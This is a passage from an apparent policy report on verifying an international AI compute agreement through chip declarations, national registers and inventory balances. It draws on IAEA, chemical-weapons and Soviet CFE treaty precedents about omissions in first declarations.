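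Building RA-18 at Ruritania's research centre, for example, appears in three of the IAEA sample declarations. The research declaration lists a study of laser enrichment there. The site declaration gives the floor area and notes that the agency behind the study leases about a third of it. The manufacturing declaration adds that a company in the same building can make 200 centrifuges a year and has made 20. The ten-year plan includes laboratory tests of the laser method if the study goes well. In the next update, the agency has expanded its work and leases half the building. The larger lease is consistent with the expanded work. If the laser project had disappeared from the research declaration while the agency took more space, an evaluator would want to know why.

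The samples also contain a mismatch, probably by accident. Ruritania reports two exports of nuclear-grade graphite during 2001, both made by a company called United Carbon. Its manufacturing declarations for that year list a different graphite producer and omit United Carbon. The company might have sold old stock, or the IAEA's staff may not have meant the examples to be complete. In a real declaration, an evaluator could spot the mismatch without leaving the office and ask the state to clarify it, as Article 2 allows.

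For AI, suppose that Marrow Creek declares 30,000 chips and 60 megawatts, as before, but its site plan shows a substation and a cooling plant sized for 100 megawatts. The map labels a third building as storage, and the operator's plans include no expansion. The extra 40 megawatts could run about 27,000 more chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. There may be a harmless reason, such as spare capacity or a factory next door that shares the substation. But if the state is hiding chips there, it has to falsify the power figure, the site plan, the building's use and the expansion plan, and keep the four consistent in every update, whereas a state that declares only a chip count has to falsify just that number.

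This works best against cheating at or near declared sites. John Carlson, a safeguards specialist, notes in VERTIC's *Is the Additional Protocol ‘Optional’?* (2011) that the Iraqi case showed a secret programme may well have no obvious links to the declared one. A hidden data center with its own power plant and smuggled chips might contradict nothing in the declaration. Careful officials can also write statements that are consistent with one another but all false.

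### The work it makes

A state with five nuclear sites normally begins with 12 separate declarations under the Protocol. After that it reports only changes, and the IAEA supplies software for this. The more than 120 states with little or no nuclear material can file declarations that the IAEA booklet describes as short and simple. An AI agreement could make the same allowance for countries with few chips, but not for the United States or China. If a country had 300 covered sites with ten structures each (invented numbers), its officials would have to describe 3,000 structures and keep the descriptions up to date.

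Vague rules make declarations worse as well as more laborious. The first reporting guidelines, from 1997, mostly repeated the treaty's wording on research, and by 2004 the IAEA acknowledged that states and its own staff needed something clearer. Some projects are still hard to classify, because the rules cover research on reactor safety but not research on health effects or better maintenance, and many projects involve more than one of these. Two honest governments could report the same project differently, and an evaluator might mistake the difference for concealment. The term "large-scale training research" would cause similar arguments in an AI agreement, since a company that fine-tunes a finished model for a customer might call this research or ordinary business.

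The IAEA asks states to send their updates early so that it does not receive a "sudden flood of data" on 15 May. Negotiators of an AI agreement could avoid this by giving each country a different due date, although countries are easier to compare when their figures describe the same day. Late reports also hinder evaluation, because an evaluator cannot compare a site plan with a power figure that has not arrived.

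### Is the Protocol optional?

Some states refuse the Protocol, and they have a respectable legal argument that it is voluntary. Several participants in the negotiations of 1996 and 1997 described it that way, as did two successive heads of the IAEA, Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei. In 2010, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recorded in their review conference's final document that concluding a protocol is a state's "sovereign decision".

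Carlson disputes this in his article for VERTIC. Non-nuclear-weapon states that join the treaty promise to accept "the Agency's safeguards system", and he argues that this system was never fixed. These states have already agreed to declare all their nuclear material and to let the IAEA check their declarations, and the Protocol only spells out what such checks require. He also points out that most of the states concerned have accepted a protocol. By March 2011, 55 of the 62 non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty with significant nuclear activities had signed one, and 47 had brought one into force. Of the seven that had not signed, Brazil, Egypt and Syria had said they did not intend to.

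Carlson is persuasive about why states should accept the Protocol, but his reading of their obligations is weaker, since the treaty's members had endorsed the opposite view only a year earlier. By June 2025, 144 states had protocols in force, according to the IAEA (2025), up from 106 in March 2011. But 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements still had none.

The nuclear-weapon states have even more freedom, because the IAEA model lets each of them choose which measures to accept. An AI agreement could not give the United States and China the same choice, because they have the most chips and are the countries it would most need to check.

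Negotiators would therefore do better to put the wider declaration into the original agreement than to add it later as a protocol. However, a government that would have accepted a simple chip register might reject an agreement that also demands site plans and research reports. If negotiators did leave the wider declaration for a later protocol, suppliers could try to make accepting it a condition of sale. By 2011, nuclear suppliers had struggled for years to agree on such a condition, and two members of their group, Brazil and Argentina, were themselves refusing the Additional Protocol. The United States has less to bargain with in China's case because it already withholds its best chips, so it would have to offer to sell some of them.

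## Collecting the data at home: a national compute register

Private companies own most AI chips, and in most countries they can buy and install them without telling the government. A state that joined a compute agreement would therefore need a national compute register, its own record of AI chips and data centers, before it could fill in a declaration.

### From a plant's ledger to a national report

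Governments have kept registers of nuclear material for decades. Every comprehensive safeguards agreement requires the state to run a national system of accounting for and control of this material, as the IAEA's *ISSAS guidelines* (2005) explain. The accounting starts inside each plant. In the scheme set out in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook*, the operator divides the plant into "material balance areas", zones whose inputs and outputs staff can measure. Staff measure the material at set points and log it in batches. From time to time they also measure everything on hand and compare the result with the books:

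$$\text{unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{received} - \text{shipped} - \text{scrapped}) - \text{measured stock}$$

The plant then reports to a national authority. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires an initial inventory report and then regular accounting reports, and plants must keep both operating records and accounts. They also need a procedure for shipments where the sender and receiver measured different amounts, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. A central US database combines the reports on government and private material, and its staff check them before other officials use the figures.

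The same bookkeeping would work for chips. Suppose Marrow Creek starts a quarter with 24,000 H100s, receives 1,200, ships out 300 and scraps 150. Its books should show 24,750 chips. A stocktake finds 24,730, so 20 are missing. Staff can count chips exactly because they are separate objects, whereas a gap of 0.08 percent at a nuclear plant might be put down to measurement error. The 20 missing H100s are also more than the 16 that Scher and colleagues' draft lets an owner hold undeclared. To rule out a missing cluster of 16, Marrow Creek's accounts would have to be accurate to about one chip in 1,500.

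Nuclear regulators have an advantage over compute regulators because nobody can legally run an enrichment plant without a licence, whereas anyone can buy a server. Licensing means that nuclear regulators already know where the plants are and can close them.

### Legal authority

The United States submitted its first industrial declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention about three years late because it joined the treaty before writing the domestic rules needed to collect the data. The convention took effect in April 1997, and members had 30 days to submit these declarations. The United States had ratified it that month, but ratification did not oblige any company to report its chemicals. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, the Commerce Department issued its regulations only at the end of 1999, and the declarations followed in 2000. In the meantime, inspectors could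 visit commercial chemical plants in other member countries but not in the United States.

The draft AI agreement allows 120 days for the first register. If a country took as long to issue its regulations as the United States did for chemicals, the regulations alone would miss that deadline by more than two years. Governments should therefore pass the domestic law before they ratify.

Weak authority can also stop a survey that has already begun. In January 2024, the US Energy Information Administration used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. Miners sued, and by March the agency had dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers. Such a survey could provide the power data for a declaration, but little information about AI chips.

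A newer American rule may be open to a similar challenge. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know that it will rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not cover computing sold as a service. The department had also supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough.

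### Who reports

Malaysia is now working out who should report data on AI chips. It plans to make data centers disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip) they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that some parties had rented space in local data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, warns in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that colocation operators may not be able to see who ultimately uses the computing power.

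As at Marrow Creek, the owner of the chips should have to report them, and sellers and importers should have to report the same chips separately. An owner who wanted to hide a purchase would then need the seller's help.

### Identifying chips and recording transfers

Most registry designs in the research literature track individual chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues describe an international registry in which each chip would have a unique identifier. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a directory of chip owners, from which inspectors could choose chips to examine.

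Baker and colleagues think that registering individual chips would help but is not strictly necessary, because other layers of their system, such as sensors and whistleblowers, could serve some of the same purposes. But the sensors are not ready yet, while chips already have serial numbers. For an agreement in the next few years, registering chips looks like the easier option.

Software can collect some of this data automatically. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence program, which lets the company verify the identity and location of chips during US government inspections. The program covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence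 obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, Fleet Intelligence can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Marrow Creek's 24,000 H100s are from an older generation and would not get that check. TecnoAndroid also notes that a chip's location does not show who is using it.

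The record of transfers also has to include replacements for faulty chips. If 5 percent of Marrow Creek's 30,000 chips failed each year (an invented rate), the operator would have to record about 1,500 replacements, each with a new serial number. If it left them out, the serial numbers on site would soon stop matching the register, and an honest operator would look suspicious.

### Audits, penalties and the national office

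An auditor with a list of serial numbers can pick some at random and ask to see those chips, rather than checking every one. If 1 percent of the 24,750 H100s listed for Marrow Creek were missing, a sample of about 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. If only 20 were missing, she would need to sample about 3,400 for the same chance. Sampling from the list would never find a chip that the owner had kept off the register, so the office also needs sales records to check the total.

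Fines may not deter a company that expects to gain a great deal from a secret cluster, and losing access to new chips would probably worry it more. The remote-access rule already works partly this way. Suppliers are expected to obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data center does not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Nvidia, by contrast, has not disclosed any penalty for a neocloud that refuses to run its software.

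The national office then has to turn company reports into a declaration. It removes duplicates, queries figures that look wrong, converts chip counts into H100-equivalents and leaves out whatever the agreement does not require. It also needs enough authority to question the armed forces, because other countries will be especially interested in military chips. One office should handle the whole job, unlike in Malaysia, where the trade ministry is collecting information on customers while the digital ministry drafts the law.

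Since 2004, the IAEA has reviewed national accounting systems for states that ask (IAEA 2021). When it plans its own work in a state, it also considers how effective that state's system is, according to its guidance for national authorities. An AI verification body could do both, so that it would know how a state had produced its figures before it had to judge them.

### What governments collect now

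None of the existing or planned schemes would fill in a whole entry for a site like Marrow Creek.

| Scheme | Threshold | Status in early December 2026 | What it would fill in | What it would leave empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data-center reporting | 500 kilowatts of installed IT power | Reporting began in 2024 | Municipality, owner, operator, power | Type and number of AI chips, serial numbers, interconnects |
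| US executive order of 2023 | $10^{20}$ operations per second | Revoked in January 2025 | Location, total computing speed | Type and number of chips, serial numbers, power |
| US Chip Security Act | Any covered chip sent abroad | In the final defence bill, which has not yet passed | Location and end-user of exported chips | All chips inside the United States |
| US remote-access rule | 12 million TPP rented to companies from restricted countries | In force | Some tenants and their owners | Most other fields |
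| Malaysia's planned law | Not announced | Bill expected in 2027 | Operator, location, power, number of imported GPUs | Chips outside US export controls; serial numbers undecided |
| Chinese national statistics | Not applicable | Published | National computing speed | Every field for individual sites |

The European Union has the most complete record of data center buildings. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of power available for their computers, not counting cooling, to report each year. That much power can run at least 330 H100s, about 20 times the draft agreement's threshold. The scheme exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, which an AI agreement could hardly do.

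President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to a compute declaration. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of $10^{20}$ operations per second, about 100,000 H100s. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the department had finished the rule. A register that other governments will rely on needs a firmer basis than an executive order, which the next president can revoke.

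The Chip Security Act has much better prospects. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

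*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the act offered in June, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and current end-user of every covered chip sent abroad. The department could demand the necessary information from the companies that design, make, sell or distribute the chips, and punish violations under export-control law. Eastland's sources said that the bill had changed little by December. Laiba Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. She is right about its value, but the record would be of limited use for an American declaration because Huizenga's text excludes chips inside the United States.

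The remote-access rule has a similar gap. Its threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), but it counts only the computing power a data center provides to companies from the restricted countries. A site with 100,000 chips and no such customers can stay below it. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries. American companies are exempt if the transactions are reported, but lawyers disagree about who must report them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter must, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the recipients must, every month.

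Malaysia's law would cover only GPUs that fall under US export controls. That makes sense for a government trying to satisfy the US government, but a data center with only Chinese chips would not have to report them. An international agreement would need data on Chinese chips as well as US-controlled ones.

China's industry ministry publishes totals for the country's computing power, with a separate figure for AI hardware. Officials presumably calculate these totals from more detailed data collected from provinces or companies, so the government may be closer to having a register than it appears from the published figures. Outsiders cannot tell which chips the totals include.

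### Secrecy, cost, theft and state power

Secrecy is already an obstacle in Malaysia, where most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to Tan. He wants the government to set up a secure reporting channel first. The national office could see a tenant's name but leave it out of the declaration. Companies would still have to trust their own government, and some of them compete with state-owned firms.

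Cost is a weaker objection for large companies, which already track their equipment, than for a university with three servers, which would need to learn the rules and file a report every quarter. The industry's complaints have mostly concerned tracking technology, which a basic register doesn't need because it relies only on serial numbers, reports and visits. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026), but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

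The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks built into chips would give attackers a new way in. A register kept in an office would also avoid this problem, because it does not change the chips, but a thief who copied it would learn where a country's computing power is and who owns it. Chip makers and cloud companies already hold parts of this information, and the register would bring them together. The office should therefore store locations separately from owners and serial numbers, and let few people see both.

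The hardest objection to answer is that a register gives the government power over private computing. Officials who know which company supplies a developer's chips can put pressure on that supplier. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and they suggest limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Huizenga's text addresses a related fear by barring the Commerce Department from using the act to require kill switches in chips. A register law could similarly forbid officials from using the data for anything except the declaration and its enforcement, and let owners sue over violations. These limits depend on independent courts. In a country without such courts, the register would give the state another means of control, and a foreign verification body could do little about it.

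## Making the first declaration: what past regimes' first declarations left out

A verification body measures every later change against a state's first declaration, so an omission there can last for years. Suppose Marrow Creek's operator declares 24,000 H100s and leaves out another 2,000 in a warehouse. The next quarter's books start from 24,000, and each quarterly stocktake will match the books because the 2,000 were never entered. Hiding chips bought after the agreement began would be harder, since the seller would report the sale. On the assumptions used earlier (16-bit precision and 40 percent of peak speed), the warehouse chips could complete a prohibited training run about two weeks after installation.

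Iraq, South Africa, the Soviet Union and Libya each made a first declaration that left out something other governments badly wanted to know. The reasons differed, and each could apply to chips.

### Stocks held back

In April 1991, UN Security Council Resolution 687, the Gulf War ceasefire resolution, required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to declare what it had within 15 days. Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological weapons or a programme to build nuclear ones. It admitted to secret uranium enrichment in July, after inspectors had photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. It took four years to admit to an offensive biological programme, and it admitted filling weapons with biological agents only after Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected in August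 1995.

The IAEA had been inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear material for years before the 1991 Gulf War. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) traces the agency's methods back to checks on individual reactors and the fuel supplied for them. Even when done perfectly, such checks can miss a building that the state has not declared.

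Iraq also destroyed some undeclared weapons in secret in 1991 and later could not prove it. Inspectors were still trying to account for them when the United States invaded in 2003. Most of the missing weapons no longer existed by then, but inspectors could not tell whether Iraq was lying when it said so.

Libya's omission lasted longer, even though inspectors had approved its declaration. In March 2004, Libya declared about 23 tonnes of mustard gas and no filled munitions to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Libya Submits Initial Chemical Weapons Declaration* (OPCW, 2004) quotes the organisation's head calling the declaration "full and accurate". Two weeks later, inspectors had counted everything on the list and confirmed that it was accurate, according to the OPCW (2004). Whether the list was complete came up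 again only after Muammar Gaddafi's government had fallen. On 1 November 2011, more than seven years after the declaration, the new authorities reported that they had found more weapons (OPCW, 2011).

The undeclared stock was small, a fraction of what Libya had declared, according to an OPCW spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*. The final operation to destroy Libya's mustard gas disposed of 517 artillery shells, eight bombs and 45 plastic tubes of the agent, many of them previously undeclared, according to Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014). It is unclear whether Gaddafi's officials hid the undeclared weapons or lost track of them. The new government was unsure whether the shells it had found counted as chemical weapons and asked inspectors to decide (OPCW, 2012). The inspectors confirmed that they did.

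The gap in Libya's declaration was exposed only after a revolution. In Syria, too, inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions in 2026, after the fall of the government that had made the declaration (UN Geneva, 2026). In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors' own samples contradicted the country's declared nuclear inventory within months in 1992. A verification body for AI would also need to find gaps through its own inspections, because it can't count on a change of government.

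### A history left out

South Africa's first inventory of its nuclear material may well have been complete, but it did not mention the most important fact, that the country had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh and then taken them apart. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement on 16 September and reported its nuclear material as of 30 September, according to the IAEA. It had no duty to report the bombs, because an inventory covers what exists on the counting date, and by then only their uranium was left.

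Other governments suspected from the start that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. The IAEA's *Report on the Completeness of the Inventory of South Africa's Nuclear Installations* records that the agency's members asked its head to verify that nothing was missing. Inspectors soon wondered why the country had so much weapons-grade uranium metal. On 24 March 1993, about 18 months after the date of the declared inventory, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the country's former nuclear weapons programme. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, later described the speech. The government had kept quiet partly because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

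To check the inventory, inspectors had to reconstruct what the enrichment plants had produced over many years and compare it with the stock. They eventually found no sign that material was missing. But the government had destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about the weapons programme, apparently to stop a later government from rebuilding it. South African History Online notes that this left significant gaps in the record. Destroying records can make a state's declaration harder to believe, even if the state had a defensible reason.

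### Moved or reassigned before the count

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Its 22 signatories exchanged data in Vienna on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks in the area, about half its figure of 41,580 for July 1988. American officials suspected that the Soviet data omitted 20,000 to 40,000 items of all types, according to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists' website.

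Most of the missing equipment was in Asia. The Soviet Union had moved more than 50,000 items east of the Urals in 1990, outside the area the treaty covered. According to the history on FAS, this was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister had listed the transfers in a letter to Washington that October. By January 1991, according to FAS, American intelligence had cut its estimate of the unexplained gap to between 2,000 and 3,000 items.

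So the declaration was much more accurate than it had looked, but the treaty achieved less than its negotiators had expected. The Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed* (1990) reported that the Soviet-led alliance would destroy only about half of the 100,000 weapons once expected. The number of Soviet units and sites open to inspection also fell, from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

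The Soviet Union also left out over 6,000 items that were inside the treaty's area but belonged to units it said the treaty did not cover, including naval infantry, coastal defence and the rocket forces. It had recently transferred three army divisions to the navy. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Pentagon officials called this "plain old chiseling", while other American officials thought the Soviet general staff was making a point about naval forces, which the United States had insisted on excluding.

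The treaty gave states 90 days to correct their data. In that time the Soviet Union conceded some minor categories, but almost 5,500 items remained uncounted, and President Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate. The dispute ended on 14 June 1991, seven months after the data exchange, with a compromise, explained in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, that let each side keep its reading of the treaty. The naval and coastal units kept their equipment, but the Soviet Union capped it, promised equal cuts elsewhere and accepted challenge inspections.

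The Soviet Union also pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 pieces of equipment east of the Urals by the end of 1995. Six weeks before the deadline, Russia, which had inherited the pledge, said it could not afford to finish, and the other parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. This meant that dealing with part of the equipment would take a decade, although moving it had taken months.

### The same gaps in a count of chips

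Chips sold before an agreement are the most likely to be missing from a first declaration, because nobody was tracking them. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server firms, but those records name the first buyer, who may have resold the chips. Scher and colleagues also think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The Chinese government may not know where all of these chips are, and their owners have good reason not to report them, so it could file an incomplete declaration even if it were entirely honest.

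Chips in storage are easy to overlook even when the records are good, because they draw no power and an operator may list them as spare parts. A form that covers only the chips installed at each site would miss the 2,000 in Marrow Creek's warehouse, so owners should list every chip they have, wherever it is.

The draft avoids arguments over whether broken chips count by treating them as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. It also forbids destroying them without oversight. These rules would prevent a repeat of Iraq's secret destruction, but only from the day the agreement starts. If a country had bought a million chips three years before then and 5 percent failed each year (an invented rate), about 140,000 would have failed by the start, so a country hiding 100,000 chips could claim it had scrapped them. The verification body should ask for disposal records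 made at the time, and list the chips as unexplained if there are none.

Chips in transit on the counting date can be left out of both declarations if the exporter has taken them off its books and the importer has not yet added them. A simple rule is that the exporter counts them until the importer signs for them.

State facilities are the hardest case, because a government can transfer chips to its army or an intelligence agency and then argue that the agreement covers only commercial data centers. The Soviet compromise is a useful model. Equipment of a listed type generally counted no matter which organisation held it, and the naval and coastal units were exempt from routine inspections but not from challenge inspections. An AI agreement could likewise count military chips in the national total while letting inspectors into military sites only on a specific suspicion. A rival would then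 know how many of these chips there were, though it would still worry about how they were being used.

### The counting date and the deadline

If negotiators set a counting date in the future, states can move chips before it arrives, as the Soviet Union moved tanks to Soviet Asia, outside the area its treaty covered. A worldwide agreement would leave fewer places to move chips to, but states could still send them to any country outside it.

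A better baseline would use two dates. Each state would declare how many chips it held on a date before negotiations began and on the date the agreement took effect, and explain any difference. A state with a million chips on the earlier date and 900,000 on the later one would have to say where the other 100,000 went. Other governments discovered the Soviet transfers in much the same way, because they had the 1988 figures for comparison. Some firms would struggle to work out how many chips they held on the earlier date, though most could get close from invoices. A state could falsify both figures, but it would then have to make its records for both dates agree with the sellers' records.

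The draft gives states 120 days from entry into force, much longer than Iraq's 15 days and the Chemical Weapons Convention's 30, but shorter than the Additional Protocol's 180. A very short deadline leads to careless declarations and gives dishonest states an excuse for inaccurate ones, while a long deadline gives them time to hide things. On the same assumptions as before, about 250 H100s could finish a prohibited training run before the draft's deadline for declaring them.

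The draft requires states to locate and list their covered clusters within those 120 days, and also to gather them into declared facilities. Officials are likely to lose track of some chips if states move them during the count. It would be safer to list each cluster where it is and move it afterwards.

### Largest sites first, or all at once

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues set out a schedule that starts with the largest clusters. They also calculate how long clusters of different sizes would need for a prohibited run, assuming 8-bit precision and half of peak speed:

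| Clusters above this size (H100-equivalents) | Registered by | Time for a cluster of exactly this size to complete a prohibited run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

A cluster just above each size threshold would be registered at about the time it could finish a prohibited run. Clusters near the top of each band could finish one well before they were registered. A cluster with 9,000 H100s needs about 1.3 days per run but might not be registered until day 10, by which time it could have finished seven runs.

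The argument for staging is that it matches the amount declared to the capacity to check it. Large data centers are easy to find and could be used to break the rules fastest. They also hold most of the world's AI chips, so a verification body could cover most of the chips within days. Scher and colleagues concede that staging leaves more time to hide chips. They compare it to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. That precedent isn't encouraging, since the nuclear powers kept testing underground for decades.

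Negotiators could mostly avoid this dilemma by phasing in the checks but not the declarations. Every owner of a covered cluster would report it by one early date, and inspectors would then check the clusters from largest to smallest. A state would have to commit to a figure for its small clusters before it knew how well anyone could check them. The appendix comes close to this. Owners must report all covered clusters to their own government on the first day, and the international verifiers should have the information by day 100.

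Accuracy would suffer, because many owners of small clusters would get their first reports wrong. A verification body that received thousands of errors at once might struggle to spot the deliberate ones. The first-day deadline would also be impossible to meet unless governments had already built their national registers.

### A freeze on movements

Under the appendix, officials and international inspectors would go to the major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. After that, the draft requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval for any transfer.

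A complete freeze on chip transfers until the first declarations were in would be simpler to police, because any chip shipment would be a violation. But it would also stop operators from replacing failed chips. At the failure rate assumed above, about 400 of Marrow Creek's 24,000 declared H100s would fail in 120 days. A workable freeze would therefore allow replacements in, keep failed chips on site and block other transfers until inspectors had counted the stock.

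The Soviet transfers took place during the negotiations, so a freeze that began with the agreement would not have stopped them. Governments could promise a standstill when talks open, but nobody would yet have the right to verify it. The earlier counting date would help, because a state that broke the promise would later have to account for the chips it had moved.

### Amnesty and payment

A first declaration is certain to contain honest mistakes, so states need a way to correct them without being accused of cheating. The European treaty set a precedent by allowing 90 days for corrections. This helped states correct figures, but it did not help resolve the dispute over naval units, because the Soviet Union did not accept that it had made a mistake.

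South Africa's fear of being treated like Iraq is a good argument for also offering amnesty for deliberate omissions, because a government that expects punishment will probably stay silent. But Iraq's own conduct counts against an amnesty, since it revised its declarations repeatedly and often admitted only what inspectors had already found or were about to find. An amnesty should therefore end on a fixed date and exclude anything the verification body has already asked about. Otherwise a state could leave chips out and declare them only when it was about to be caught.

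Owners of smuggled chips probably won't declare them if owning them remains illegal. They would need a separate amnesty from their own governments, and perhaps from the United States, whose export laws the smugglers broke. The US government would dislike an amnesty because it would mean accepting that China keeps hardware that US law was meant to deny it.

Scher and colleagues also propose paying owners to declare their chips. Governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility, with incentives such as cheap electricity. They could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them for secret use. At the mid-2025 price of roughly $31,000 per H100, buying 100,000 chips would cost about $3 billion. If the US government seized chips instead, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners.

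The price for unregistered chips would be hard to set. Once an agreement restricted the supply of new chips, unregistered ones would become more valuable on the black market. A government that offered last year's price might then get mainly old and broken hardware, while a generous price would reward smugglers. Payment also does little about a state's own secret project, because the government offering to buy the chips is the one hiding them. Scher and colleagues rate compensation as very useful for finding small clusters at home, but only somewhat useful for verifying what other countries have declared.

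## Checking a chip inventory against production and sales

Inspectors can compare the chips a state declares with the chips it ought to have. The sum is the one Marrow Creek's staff do each quarter, scaled up to a country:

$$\text{unaccounted for} = (\text{opening stock} + \text{made} + \text{imported} - \text{exported} - \text{certified destroyed}) - \text{declared stock}$$

A chip balance compares a state's declared stock of AI chips with the stock implied by records of production, trade and destruction. If every record is right and nobody is hiding anything, the two figures are equal. For the whole world, imports and exports cancel out, so all the declared stocks should add up to the number of AI chips ever made, minus those destroyed. The method is attractive because much of the evidence comes from manufacturers and sellers outside the declaring state.

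### What nuclear accountants do with a gap

In nuclear accounting, the gap between the amount of material in a plant's records and the amount staff measure is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, even when the plant's operator is honest, because plutonium moves through the plant as liquid and powder, some of it sticks to the pipes, and no instrument measures it perfectly. Inspectors therefore calculate how large a gap measurement errors alone would probably produce, and investigate if the real gap is larger. The gap can also be negative, when staff measure more material than the records show.

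Nuclear material accounting works badly at large plants, because measurement errors grow with the amount of material while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kilograms of plutonium is enough for one bomb. If a hypothetical plant handled 5,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1 percent, it could lose 50 kilograms, enough for six bombs, and the loss could be mistaken for measurement error. That is one reason the IAEA also uses seals and cameras.

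Chips are easier to account for than plutonium, provided everyone agrees on what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once put the number of the company's Blackwell chips at 6 million, but he was counting pieces of silicon, and each finished chip contains two. Chips can also carry serial numbers, which would let inspectors look up when a missing chip was sold and question its last known owner, as they could not for a missing kilogram of plutonium.

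Plutonium stays in a few licensed plants, while chips pass through server makers, distributors, cloud companies and resellers, and some chips break. Most of the error in a chip balance would come from poor paperwork.

### How many AI chips there are

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The *Methodology* for its sales database puts total sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with over 10 million of them sold that year.

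Nvidia makes most of these chips but doesn't regularly publish how many it sells. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI estimates the number from Nvidia's reported revenue. It splits the revenue among chip models, using what executives say on earnings calls, and then divides each model's share by an estimated price. Epoch puts the average price of an H100 in 2024 at $25,000 to $32,000, so a billion dollars of sales could mean anywhere from about 31,000 to 40,000 chips. For Google's chips, Epoch starts from the accounts of Broadcom, the supplier. In most of Epoch's 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower.

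Two companies have disclosed figures to compare with these estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that outside China the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, and 3 million Blackwells by October 2025. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only about 2 percent lower than his, but it has fewer Blackwells, which are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If Huang's round numbers are exact, the model is short by about 850,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison is also not fully independent, because Epoch raised its estimates of H100 prices partly in response to his figures.

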